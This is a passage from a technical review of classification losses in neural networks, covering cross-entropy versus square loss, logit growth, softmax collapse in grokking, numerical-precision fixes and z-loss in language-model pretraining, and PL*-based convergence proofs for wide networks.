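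They say they rescale the square loss for tasks with 42 or more classes, but their settings list k = M = 1, meaning no rescaling, for enwik8, a text dataset with 204 classes. Cross-entropy did better there, by 77.5% to 76.7%. The listed learning rate for square loss was also a tenth of the one for cross-entropy, so this result is weak evidence against a well-tuned square loss.

Rescaling also matters for the question about divergence, because it places the square loss's finite minimum at large logits. With M = 30, the minimum on ImageNet is at a margin of 30, where the cross-entropy loss would be about 10^−10, far below what ordinary training reaches.

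The cross-entropy weights also had little opportunity to diverge. Fine-tuning BERT took three epochs. On ImageNet, both losses came with an L2 penalty on the weights, so cross-entropy had a finite minimum too. Only the two CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy with both losses. Cross-entropy scored 0.4 points higher on one and 0.1 points lower on the other.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

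Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found a case in which cross-entropy's tolerance of large logits is an advantage. They studied networks of increasing width n (the number of units per hidden layer), trained with the usual random initial weights and a single learning rate for all layers.

Suppose the learning rate is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the network's width. One step of stochastic gradient descent then changes each last-layer weight by an amount of order n^(−α). Each logit sums the effects of n such changes, which tend to reinforce one another, so it moves by about n^(1−α). For α below 1, the logits therefore grow with width. Large logits produce large gradients under square loss, which makes training unstable. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each logit never exceeds 1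 in size, and Haas and colleagues prove that the gradients and hidden activations then stay bounded for α down to 1/2.

At α = 1/2, quadrupling the width doubles the logits, but the hidden layers keep learning features at any width. At α = 1, the largest learning rate that is stable for square loss, the changes that training makes to these features vanish as the network gets wider. In the experiments, cross-entropy clearly beat square loss under this standard scheme, but not under μP, which sets the initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that training behaves similarly at every width. The logits here diverge with width after a fixed number of steps, not with training time, but the result still shows that large logits can accompany better learning.

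The variant of square loss that keeps the softmax has a different problem, which is that it can learn very slowly at first. In a noiseless model, *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* finds that this variant's learning speed is that of cross-entropy multiplied by Kp(1 − p)/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and p is the probability of the correct class. At the start p = 1/K, so the factor is 1/K, and with 1,000 classes learning begins a thousand times more slowly. The result doesn't apply to square loss on the logits.

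*Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives some theoretical support for square loss. It proves fast convergence for networks trained with square loss if the true label probabilities stay away from one half, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy does worse.

### Why the choice may not matter

In a linear model with enough features, cross-entropy and square loss can lead to exactly the same classifier. As before, we reverse the sign of every input labelled −1, so that the margin of example n is w·x_n. On separable data, cross-entropy leads to the max-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest vector with every margin at least 1. Square loss, with gradient descent from zero, leads to the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the shortest vector with every margin exactly 1, if one exists.

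The max-margin and square-loss solutions can point in quite different directions. For the sign-adjusted inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), the max-margin vector is (1, 0), with margins of 1 and 2. Square loss penalises the second margin for exceeding 1, so its solution is (1, −1), at 45° to the max-margin vector.

If every example is a support vector, however, all the margins in the max-margin solution equal 1 and the two vectors coincide. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n for n examples with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, if

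d > 10 n log n + n − 1

For 1,000 examples, that is about 70,000 features. The result holds for any labels fixed in advance, including random ones. In *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) found the precise threshold, d = 2n log n, which is about 13,800 features for 1,000 examples.

A rough calculation explains this threshold. The minimum-norm interpolator, Σ α_n x_n, equals the max-margin vector exactly when no coefficient α_n is negative. Each input has a squared length of about d, so if the inputs were exactly at right angles, every coefficient would be about 1/d. But the inner product of two inputs is typically of size √d, with a random sign. Together, n of these inner products change each coefficient by a random fraction of its size, with a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The largest of n such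 changes is about √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the coefficients all stay positive if √(2 log n) × √(n/d) is below 1, or d > 2n log n.

Real classifiers may not meet this condition. For 50,000 examples the threshold is about 1.1 million independent features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Ardeshir and colleagues show that the coincidence becomes very unlikely in large datasets if the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of examples. When the features have unequal variances, the relevant dimension can be much smaller than the number of features. A wide network's many weights may not be enough to meet the condition, because its features are neither independent nor fixed during training.

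Even when both losses give the same classifier, it may not predict well. Muthukumar and colleagues show that if all features have equal variance and their number grows like a power of n with exponent above 1, the interpolator's test error approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing. If a few features have much larger variance and the label depends on one of them, every example can still be a support vector while the test error goes to zero.

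Their analysis also explains how a model can classify well with outputs that are far too small. Suppose the label is the sign of a standard normal variable g, and the model's output is sg + ch, where h is independent noise with the same distribution. The error rate is arctan(c/s)/π, which depends only on the ratio of c to s, and is 3.2% for s = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The output is still a poor estimate of g, with a mean squared error of 0.81, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

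### Keeping cross-entropy but bounding the solution

Weight decay, label smoothing and penalties on the logits can all give cross-entropy a finite minimum, but they don't lead to the same classifier. For the two examples above, (1, 0) and (2, 1), the summed logistic loss with an L2 penalty of strength 0.01 has its minimum at about (3.4, 0.1), within 2° of the max-margin direction. With smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.1 and no penalty, each example's loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, so the minimum is at (2.2, −2.2), in the same direction as the square-loss solution. The two weight vectors have similar norms, 3.4 and 3.1, but they assign the input (1, 2) to opposite classes.

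Kornblith and colleagues included such changes in their ImageNet comparison. Their logit penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared logits to the loss. They also tested the learned features on eight other image datasets, either by training a linear classifier on the fixed features or by fine-tuning the whole network. The table shows the fixed-feature results for one of these datasets, Stanford Cars, and the average over all eight after fine-tuning.

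| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Cars, fixed features | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 86.2% |
| With label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 86.3% |
| With a stronger L2 penalty on the last layer | 77.7% | 50.3% | 86.4% |
| With a logit penalty | 77.7% | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 56.1% | 86.3% |
| Square loss | 77.2% | 15.3% | 85.6% |

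The three modified versions of cross-entropy made statistically significant gains of 0.6 or 0.7 points on ImageNet. A finite minimum is unlikely to be the reason. Sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, gained 0.9 points, although, like ordinary cross-entropy, it can always fall further once every answer is right. The baseline also seems to have had an ordinary weight penalty already. A stronger penalty on the last layer may not limit the logits if the normalisation layers before it contain unpenalised scale factors, which can grow to compensate.

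Every loss that beat cross-entropy on ImageNet also separated the classes more strongly in the last hidden layer, seemingly by reducing the variation within each class. Kornblith and colleagues think this separation explains both the better ImageNet accuracy and the worse results with fixed features. The choice of loss changed the features only in roughly the last third of the network, and it mattered little after fine-tuning. Because the gains came with a change in the features, it is hard to attribute them to smaller logits.

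Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, tested common methods for improving generalisation on ten datasets. Adding a penalty term to the loss improved results only on numerical datasets, not on images. In many cases, the methods they tested made results worse.

### Weight decay and coloured borders

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied weight decay directly. They assigned each CIFAR-10 class a border colour and added a border to every training image, with the colour matching the image's class 95% of the time. A network could therefore do well in training by using only the border colour. They measured accuracy on images without borders. Their main network had six convolutional layers, about 288,000 weights and no batch normalisation, and trained for 200 epochs with AdamW.

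| Weight decay | What happened to the squared weight norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Grew to 5,000–14,000 | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | Peaked, then fell by up to 22% | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Fell by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The figures of 5,000 to 14,000 are squared norms, so the norms were about 71 to 118. Truong and Truong expected weak decay to leave the network dependent on the border, and moderate decay to move it slowly towards solutions with smaller weights that recognise the object. Consistent with this, the caption to their plot places the best clean accuracy, about 58%, in the middle range. But according to the ranges in their text, it occurred at weak decay, where the weights were largest.

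The sweep shows that this network can still reach the best clean accuracy with large weights, and that very strong decay can greatly reduce accuracy. According to the paper, decay that strong suppresses learning, so the low accuracy doesn't show that small weights classify badly. The sweep can't show whether unlimited growth is harmful, because every run had some weight decay. Clean accuracy here is also more a measure of resistance to a misleading cue than of ordinary test performance. The paper reports repeated runs only at a decay of 0.1, where four runs averaged 58.5% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so small differences between settings mean little.

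Other networks and datasets gave different patterns. A ResNet-18 without normalisation did best at moderate decay, with clean accuracies of 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour was the misleading cue, accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 87.0% as stronger decay reduced the squared norm from about 20,000 to 550.

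Weight decay also affects different architectures differently. Before a batch normalisation layer, it acts more like a higher learning rate, because smaller weights change direction more at each step. Truong and Truong compared two ResNet-18 networks at the same decay, one with batch normalisation and one with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately. The squared norm fell by about two-thirds from its peak in both, but clean accuracy was 78.1% with batch normalisation and 50.5% with group normalisation.

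## When large logits stop the training itself

In a linear model trained on separable data, the exact gradient of the cross-entropy is never zero, however large the margins become. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so at a large enough margin they round the loss and part of the gradient to exactly zero.

If a two-class classifier outputs logits (20, 0) and class 1 is correct, the loss is log(1 + exp(−20)), where exp(−20) is about 0.000000002. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.00000012. Adding exp(−20) to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and the computed loss is log 1 = 0. The computed probability of class 1 is also exactly 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is the probability minus the target, so it is computed as 0 instead of about −0.000000002.

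The slope for class 2 does not round to zero, because it equals exp(−20)/(1 + exp(−20)) and the format can store numbers as small as 10^−38 as long as they are not added to 1. The two slopes should cancel exactly, but after rounding they do not.

With d significant binary digits, the loss rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about d log 2. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give these limits:

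| Format | Significant binary digits | Margin at which the loss becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 8 | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 |

(With more than two classes, the limit can be higher by up to log(K − 1), because the exponentials of all the wrong logits add up.)

Plain gradient descent approaches these limits slowly. In the one-weight model, gradient flow reaches a margin of 16.6 at about t = 17 million. After 4,000 epochs, the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues had an average training loss of 0.00003, which corresponds to a margin of about 10, although some examples may have had much larger margins. Adam can reach these limits much sooner because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

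### Grokking and softmax collapse

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy is perfect. Researchers usually study it on small arithmetic tasks. In addition modulo 113, for example, the network is given two whole numbers below 113 and must predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. It often fits the training pairs quickly, stays near chance on the test pairs for thousands of steps, and then becomes almost perfect on them. With small training sets, the late rise usually happens only with weight decay or some other regularisation.

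Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this need for regularisation to rounding. They trained a one-layer transformer and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, using the full training set at every step and no weight decay. They call the point at which an example's computed loss becomes exactly zero softmax collapse. On modular addition, test accuracy stopped rising when softmax collapse began. Collapse began earlier with smaller training sets, which are easier to fit. When 40% of the pairs were used for training, it began before test accuracy had risen at all.

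In a further check, they took a network that was still improving and removed the correct-class gradients from epoch 6,000 onwards. Its test accuracy stopped improving in much the same way.

The margins get this large because, after the network has fitted the data, most of each update scales up the logits. In a homogeneous network, this means moving the weights along their current direction. Prieto and colleagues found a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between the updates to the output layer and this scaling direction. The max-margin theory would lead us to expect this, because once the direction of the weights has almost settled, most of the remaining movement is along it.

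### Three ways to prevent the collapse

Prieto and colleagues tested their explanation with three changes to training, all without weight decay.

Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while 16-bit arithmetic had the opposite effect. With only 40% of the pairs, however, even 64-bit arithmetic did not produce grokking.

Next, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

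s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

They call the result StableMax. For logits (20, −20), the ordinary loss is about 4 × 10^−18, which rounds to zero even in 64-bit arithmetic if the calculation adds exp(−40) to 1. The StableMax loss is 0.002. The two-layer network now grokked on modular addition with 40% of the pairs, on finding the parity of a few hidden bits, and on 200 MNIST digits. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

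StableMax changes more than the rounding, though. Its loss has a polynomial tail, so even a linear model trained with it would not converge to the max-margin direction. The 64-bit test isolates rounding better but had a smaller effect.

The third change was to the optimiser. Called ⊥Grad, it removes the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights w:

g − (w·g/‖w‖²) w

For w = (3, 4) and g = (−1, 0), removing the component of g along w leaves (−0.64, 0.48), which is at right angles to w. With this method, training and test accuracy rose almost together, without the long delay between them. On subtraction modulo 113, the transformer trained with the gradient-descent version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On modular addition, the method was also faster than the best weight decay setting that Prieto and colleagues found.

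This last result suggests that scaling delays learning even before rounding stops it. Rounding can also block weight updates directly, since a step smaller than about 3 × 10^−8 leaves a 32-bit weight of 1 unchanged. Prieto and colleagues saw this happen to a growing share of updates under plain gradient descent.

### Weight norm or logit scale

Larger weights lengthen the delay before grokking, but they also produce larger logits, so it is hard to tell whether the weight norm or the logit size is responsible. In June 2026, Truong separated the two in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* by rescaling all the weight matrices after each training step to hold their total norm at a chosen value, and dividing the logits by a fixed temperature. A higher temperature then gave smaller logits at the same norm.

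The networks had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned addition modulo 59 or 97 from 40% of the pairs, with 12 random seeds per setting. The table shows the median number of steps to reach 90% test accuracy. The logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after division by the temperature, measured near that step.

| Weight norm | Temperature | Logit scale, modulo 59 | Steps, modulo 59 | Logit scale, modulo 97 | Steps, modulo 97 |
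|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 31.7 | 1,775 |
| 15% higher | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 43.0 | 6,050 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 | 35.1 | 3,050 |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 29.1 | 1,762 |

Raising the norm by 15% multiplied the number of steps by 3.4. Returning the logit scale to its baseline while keeping the higher norm removed 83% of the extra steps for modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of steps, and adding the norm explained only one or two percentage points more. The regression is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because the logit scale at the moment of grokking is an outcome of training.

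Changing the temperature hardly affected the time needed to fit the training set, which stayed between 175 and 250 steps, so it did not simply speed up all learning. With square loss, the targets fix the size of the logits, and changing the temperature barely moved their scale. Raising the norm still lengthened training with this loss, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

Rounding did not cause the delay at the 15% higher norm. No examples had collapsed, and a 64-bit run took 12,160 steps, close to the 32-bit run's 12,750. At a 25% higher norm, 31% of the examples collapsed in 32-bit arithmetic, yet that network grokked after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit network had not grokked after 60,000. Rounding errors seem to have helped here, the opposite of what Prieto and colleagues found without weight decay.

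These figures come from small networks on one kind of task. Changing the temperature also shortened the delay in a transformer without normalisation layers, from about 16,100 steps to 3,500, but its logit scale was too erratic to calculate how much of the norm's effect came through it. Truong writes that the norm was fixed before the networks had fitted the training data, but the listed starting point, step 500, comes after the listed fitting times. This discrepancy should matter little for delays of thousands of steps.

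### Loss spikes and a safer softmax

Softmax collapse can also make training unstable. In exact arithmetic, the slopes of the loss with respect to all the logits add up to zero, because the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1. Under gradient descent, the average of the output layer's weight vectors therefore never moves. After collapse, the correct class's slope is zero but the others are still positive, so the slopes add up to r, the small total probability of the wrong classes. With learning rate η and K classes, each step then moves the average weight vector by about

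−(ηr/K) × the average feature vector

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that this starts a feedback loop. The average weight vector drifts away from the average feature vector, which then drifts the opposite way, and under their assumptions both grow exponentially. Without rounding, the theory for separable data predicts only logarithmic growth.

Eventually some margins fall back below the rounding limit, and the correct-class gradient reappears. By then Adam's running average of squared gradients is tiny, so dividing by its square root produces a very large step. In one spike, the typical change in an output weight rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these spikes. Subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient, so that they sum to zero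 again, also removed them.

Barron and colleagues correct the calculation itself. Let s be the sum of exp(−(z_y − z_j)) over the wrong classes j, where y is the correct class. The loss is log(1 + s), and standard numerical libraries have a function, log1p, that computes this accurately from s without first adding 1. The slope for the correct class is

−s/(1 + s)

Standard code instead computes 1/(1 + s) − 1, which is the same number in exact arithmetic but rounds to zero when s is small. The new version works in 32-bit arithmetic up to a margin of about 88, where the exponentials become too small to store.

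With the correction, a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on addition modulo 31 rose in average test accuracy from 94.3% to 100% in 32-bit arithmetic, and from 93.3% to 100% in bfloat16. The standard versions varied by 5 to 7 points between seeds, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the loss spikes disappeared. On a harder task without weight decay, a spike cut the standard version's accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version kept improving to 85%.

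Spikes aren't always harmful. In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, test accuracy stepped up with each spike. Barron and colleagues suggest that in networks with a normalisation layer before the output and no weight decay, spikes can help by enlarging the weights, which reduces the effective learning rate.

Once the rounding error is gone, weight decay and Adam's stability constant ε together limit the margin. The weights stop moving when, for each weight θ with gradient g and weight decay λ,

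|g|/(|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

If |g| is much smaller than ε, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. Gradients shrink like exp(−m) as the margin m grows, so m levels off near log(1/ε), ignoring constants. For the default ε = 10^−8, the predicted margin is 18.4 and the measured margin was 17.9. For ε = 10^−12, the predicted margin is 27.6 and the measured margin was 27.4. The default therefore lets margins grow just past the 32-bit limit of 16.6, whereas ε = 10^−7 would stop them at about 16.1. Without weight decay, the margins kept growing.

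The first published code had its own bug, which made gradients undefined when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity. Such logits are routine in language models, which mask out later words. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) showed that tests on randomly generated inputs can find the original rounding errors, and proposed a version of the code that also handles masking.

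### Ordinary images and text

Most of these experiments use conditions that favour collapse, such as small datasets, full-batch training and no weight decay. Liu and colleagues found spikes on the full CIFAR-10 training set, but with full batches. When they trained an image network in batches of 256, no spikes appeared, although about half of the examples had collapsed after a million steps and the logits grew quickly late in training. The examples that had not collapsed still supplied gradients, which kept Adam's step sizes from growing too large.

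If collapse were a serious problem in ordinary training, preventing it should improve accuracy. Prieto and colleagues tried their methods on a ResNet-18 for images and a small GPT-2 for text, using weight decay in every run. The text column shows how often the correct next token was among the model's top five guesses.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
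| Ordinary softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

The only clear gain was 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 with ⊥Grad. StableMax did much worse on the two largest tasks, though its slower-growing function may be the cause. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

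Collapse does occur for some tokens in language models. In a 110-million-weight model, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these tokens were parts of fixed phrases such as "example.org". But computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic did not slow the growth of the logits. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 498 with the 64-bit loss and 183 with the 32-bit loss.

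### Logit growth in language models

Language models have a separate problem with large logits. In exact arithmetic, the loss depends only on the differences between logits, so the average logit can drift far from zero without affecting it. On a computer, the drift reduces precision. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first class should have a probability of 0.142. But bfloat16 stores only whole numbers between 128 and 256, so 128.5 can become 128, and the probability falls to 0.091. With logits of 0.5 and 0, the margin would be the same but there would be no rounding error.

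The drift comes largely from Adam. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are −2, 1 and 1, which add up to zero. If Adam divides each by its own typical size, they become −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the average output vector moves. This can happen even when the data are not separable.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) links this drift to runs that appear stable for most of training and then fail permanently. The researchers trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the usual compute-optimal amount, at a high peak learning rate of 0.1. Models that stored and computed the output layer in bfloat16 failed first. Those that stored it in 32 bits but computed in bfloat16 failed later, and those that used 32 bits for both stayed stable with all five seeds. The logits grew in the stable runs too, so growth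 alone did not cause the failures.

The corrected softmax of Barron and colleagues delayed the failures in the all-bfloat16 setting but did not prevent them, because the logits already contain the rounding error when they reach the softmax.

Developers use several remedies. Google introduced z-loss with its PaLM model in 2022, and later models such as OLMo 2 adopted it. It adds a penalty of

λ (log Z)², where Z = exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)

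usually with λ = 0.0001. Google's Gemma 2 instead replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Stollenwerk and colleagues propose subtracting the average output vector from all the output vectors after each step. Chen and colleagues train the output layer with gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam, which preserves the zero sum.

None of these remedies gives cross-entropy a finite minimum on separable data. With z-loss, the correct logit can stay at 0 while all the others go to minus infinity. Z then approaches 1, so both the penalty and the cross-entropy approach zero without reaching it. Gemma's cap works like the earlier tanh example, which also had no finite minimum. Centring doesn't change the probabilities, and a different optimiser still minimises the same loss. The success of these remedies is therefore evidence that the overall level of the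 logits matters, but it provides little evidence about growing margins.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared most of these methods on models with 16 to 221 million weights at seven learning rates. For the largest model, the average excess over the best loss was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with the cap and 0.06 with centring. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) reports that a low z-loss can make the penalty look successful even when the numerical headroom it should protect stays the same or shrinks.

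Experiments also differ on which way the logits drift. In an influential 2023 study, average logits in small models drifted towards minus infinity. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce this, even with the same code base, and saw the logits grow in the positive direction instead. They suspect that a peculiarity of Google's software and TPU chips explains the difference. Chen and colleagues also saw failures late in training on Nvidia chips, in models with 404 million weights, though still with Google's software.

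The evidence is thinnest for large models trained with normal settings. Both comparisons of remedies used small models and raised the learning rate to provoke failures, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models. Their study of late failures also trained without weight decay, and adding weight decay delays the onset of these failures.

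## Convergence proofs that keep the weights near their starting point

A deep network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so it is not obvious why gradient descent can fit the training data at all. From 2018 onwards, theorists explained this for very wide networks trained with square loss. Such a network can fit its data while its weights stay close to their random starting values, and within that range it behaves almost like a linear model.

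To keep the formulas short, suppose the network has a single output. Let f_i(w) be its output on training example i, y_i the target, and r_i = f_i(w) − y_i the error. With n examples, the square loss is

ℒ(w) = ½ Σ r_i²

### The tangent kernel

Write ∇f_i for the gradient of the output on example i with respect to all the weights. The tangent kernel K(w) is the n × n matrix with entries

K_ij = ∇f_i · ∇f_j

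From here on, K is this matrix and not the number of classes. Each entry measures how much a small step that raises the output on one example changes the output on another. In a linear model the gradient ∇f_i is the input x_i, so K never changes. In a neural network K generally depends on the weights. If there are several classes, K has one row and one column for each logit on each example.

Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity −Σ r_j ∇f_j, so by the chain rule

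dr_i/dt = ∇f_i · dw/dt = −Σ_j K_ij r_j

If K stayed constant, the errors would split into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of K (a direction that K only scales). The part along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would decay like exp(−λt), so the part with the smallest eigenvalue would decay slowest. The smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when the n gradients are linearly independent. This requires at least as many weights as examples, and the gradients can't be linearly independent if two examples have the same input.

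### The PL* condition

The gradient of the loss is Σ r_i ∇f_i. Its squared length is

‖∇ℒ‖² = Σ_i Σ_j r_i K_ij r_j ≥ λ_min(K) Σ r_i² = 2 λ_min(K) ℒ

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue. Wherever this eigenvalue is at least some positive number μ, it follows that

½‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ μℒ

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) calls this the PL* condition. It adapts a condition that Polyak proposed in 1963, which has the loss minus its minimum on the right-hand side. Under PL*, the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero, so training cannot get stuck at a point with positive loss.

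Published versions of the condition differ from the one above by a factor of 2. The 2021 paper first states it without the ½ on the left, although its proofs include it. Belkin's survey includes that ½ but omits the one in the square loss. In either version, a kernel with smallest eigenvalue λ satisfies the condition with μ = 2λ rather than the μ = λ derived above. This difference affects only constants in the results below.

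A model with two weights, a and b, shows how PL* differs from convexity. Suppose its output on the only training example is ab and the target is 1. The loss is zero along the curve ab = 1. It is not convex near any point on this curve, because the minima of a convex function form a convex set and the curve bends. The tangent kernel is the number a² + b², so PL* holds with constant μ wherever a² + b² ≥ μ. It fails at a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss of an over-parameterised model is typically not convex even close to a minimum, but satisfies PL* over most of the weight space.

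### Exponential decay and a short path

Along gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇ℒ‖², which under PL* is at most −2μℒ. Therefore

ℒ(t) ≤ ℒ(0) exp(−2μt)

Gradient descent has a similar guarantee. If β is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss and the step size η is at most 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇ℒ‖², and so multiplies it by at most 1 − ημ.

The weights move at speed ‖∇ℒ‖, so integrating the gradient norm over time gives the length of their path. PL* makes the gradient norm at least √(2μℒ), and this gives

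d√ℒ/dt = −‖∇ℒ‖²/(2√ℒ) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇ℒ‖

Integrating from 0 to t and rearranging,

path length up to time t ≤ √(2/μ) (√ℒ(0) − √ℒ(t)) ≤ √(2ℒ(0)/μ)

The speed falls exponentially, so the path has finite length even though training goes on forever. The weights converge to a limit where the loss is zero. The same calculation for gradient descent gives a path at most twice as long.

Suppose training in the two-weight model starts at (2, 0), where the loss is ½ and the kernel is 4. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the kernel never drops below 4. With μ = 4, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−8t), and the path length is at most √(1/4) = 0.5. The weights end at about (2.06, 0.49), which is 0.49 from the start.

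The bound is not always this close. In *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019) showed that under Polyak's original condition, the path is at most about √κ times the straight-line distance to the nearest minimum, where κ = β/μ. They also proved that, up to logarithms, the worst-case ratio in d dimensions is at least the smaller of √d and κ^(1/4).

The distance also has a lower limit. If the matrix of all the output gradients never stretches a vector by more than a factor G, then moving the weights by a distance D changes the outputs by at most GD. Any solution is therefore at least ‖r(0)‖/G from the starting point, where ‖r(0)‖ is the length of the initial error vector.

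### What width does

All this assumes that the smallest eigenvalue stays above μ along the path. This holds for a wide network because its gradients hardly change when the weights move a fixed distance.

The reason is visible in a network with one hidden layer of M units and a single number x as input:

f(w) = (1/√M) Σ v_k σ(w_k x)

Each v_k is fixed at +1 or −1, and training changes only the w_k, which start as independent standard normal numbers. The activation function σ is smooth, such as tanh. The derivative of f with respect to w_k is v_k σ′(w_k x) x/√M. There are M of these derivatives, each of order 1/√M, so the length of the gradient is of order 1 at any width. For tanh and x = 1, the length is about 0.68.

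The second derivatives form a diagonal matrix, because no two of the w_k appear in the same term. Its entries are v_k σ″(w_k x) x²/√M. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so the norm shrinks like 1/√M even though the number of entries grows with M. For tanh and x = 1, it is at most 0.77/√M. With 10,000 units, moving the weights a distance of 5 changes the gradient by at most 0.04.

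*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) extended this to deep networks with smooth activations, including convolutional and residual networks. With high probability over the random starting weights, the norm of the second-derivative matrix is of order 1/√M, up to logarithms, throughout a ball of any fixed radius R, where M is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

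The kernel stays nearly constant in wide networks only if the output layer is linear, as it is when the outputs are logits. Applying a curved function φ to the output adds φ″(f) times the outer product of the gradient with itself to the second derivatives, and this term does not shrink with width. The kernel then changes during training, but PL* can still hold. If the slope of φ is at least ρ > 0 at every output the network produces, the smallest eigenvalue of the new kernel is at least ρ² times that of the old one. Convergence therefore does not require a constant kernel, as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays positive.

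To see how wide the network must be, let H be the largest norm of the second-derivative matrices in the ball. Moving by at most R changes each output's gradient by at most HR. Over n examples, the matrix of gradients changes by at most √n HR, and the kernel, which is this matrix times its transpose, by at most 2G√n HR. If the smallest eigenvalue is λ_0 at the start, then everywhere in the ball

λ_min(K) ≥ λ_0 − 2G√n HR

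The right-hand side is at least μ if H is small enough, and so if M is large enough. For a network with L hidden layers, H grows with the radius like R^(3L), and the 2021 paper arrives at a sufficient width of order

nR^(6L+2)/(λ_0 − μ)²

up to logarithms. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies this width by 256 with one hidden layer, and by about a million with three.

### Closing the circle

The argument seems circular. The weights' path is short because the loss falls fast, the loss falls fast because the kernel's smallest eigenvalue does not shrink much, and the eigenvalue does not shrink much because the path is short. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, calls this the "bootstrap structure" of such proofs.

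A proof by contradiction makes the argument rigorous. Let μ be below λ_0, let R = √(2ℒ(0)/μ), and let the network be wide enough that the smallest eigenvalue stays at least μ throughout the ball of radius R. Suppose the weights first reach the edge of the ball at time T. Until then they are inside the ball, so PL* holds and the path is no longer than √(2/μ)(√ℒ(0) − √ℒ(T)). Since the loss at time T is still positive, this length is strictly less than R, which contradicts the weights having reached the edge. They therefore stay inside the ball forever, and the loss decays exponentially to zero.

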